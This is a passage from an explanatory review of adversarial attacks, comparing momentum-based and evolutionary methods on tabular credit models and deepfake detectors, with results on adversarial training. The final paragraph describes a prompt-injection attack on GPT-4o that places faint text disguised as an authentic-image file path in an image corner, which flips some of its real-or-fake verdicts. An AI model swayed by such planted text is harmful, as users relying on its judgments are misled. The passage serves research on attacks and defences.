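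CAPGD took 1 to 9 seconds and MOEVA took 48 to 165, so Simonetto and colleagues ran CAPGD first and used MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. The combination was at least as strong as either attack alone on every network and up to five times faster than MOEVA. The hybrid image attacks saved queries in a similar way.

These results compare momentum with evolution but not transfer with queries, because CAPGD took its gradients from the target model. A black-box attacker would have to take them from a surrogate and would probably do worse. CAPGD's strength also can't be attributed to momentum alone. An earlier version without momentum left accuracy on the credit data unchanged, but CAPGD made other changes too, adding the repair step, adaptive step sizes and a second starting point.

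The protection from adversarial training varied with the model and the attack. Training on PGD examples raised RLN's accuracy on the credit data under the combined attack from 0% to 63%, so for this network the protection extended to evolutionary search. VIME's accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.4%. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) found that training on one gradient attack protected loan models well against other gradient attacks but only weakly against random salt-and-pepper noise. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even protection.

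### Deepfake detectors and a vision-language model

Deepfake detectors classify images as real or fake, so both families of attack could apply to them. *Nearly Solved?* (Levy and Liebmann, 2024) tested a genetic algorithm based on GenAttack, with a population of 10, 100 generations and an L∞ budget of 10/255. It attacked only fake video frames that the detector had classified correctly. Under attack, LaDeDa, which judges an image by patches of 9 by 9 pixels, misclassified 70% of these frames as real. The attack succeeded on only 30% against a detector built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

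Levy and Liebmann suggest that the second detector resists better because it relies on the meaning of the whole image. The comparison includes only one detector of each kind, so other differences between them could also explain the gap. The detectors correctly classified only 69% and 61% of unaltered frames. The reported average of 1,010 queries equals the number used in a full run (10 for the first population and 1,000 for the rest), so it doesn't show how soon the attack fooled a detector on a typical frame.

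They didn't try a momentum attack, but they cite a 2024 study in which adversarial examples transferred very poorly between CLIP-based detectors and convolutional ones. Given that result, a momentum attacker would need to know which type of detector the target was.

Levy and Liebmann also asked GPT-4o, a commercial vision-language model, whether frames were real or fake. They attacked it by adding faint text in a corner, made to look like a file path from a folder of authentic images, a method that is neither momentum-based nor evolutionary. This changed the verdict on 6.6% of the fakes that GPT-4o had caught, or about 20 of 301. GPT-4o's answers can vary between runs, so some of the 20 might have changed without the text. Wang and colleagues report in their 2026 review that transfer attacks now extend to object detectors and large language models, but their benchmark covers only image classifiers,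 so its success rates can't show how well momentum would work against a model like GPT-4o.
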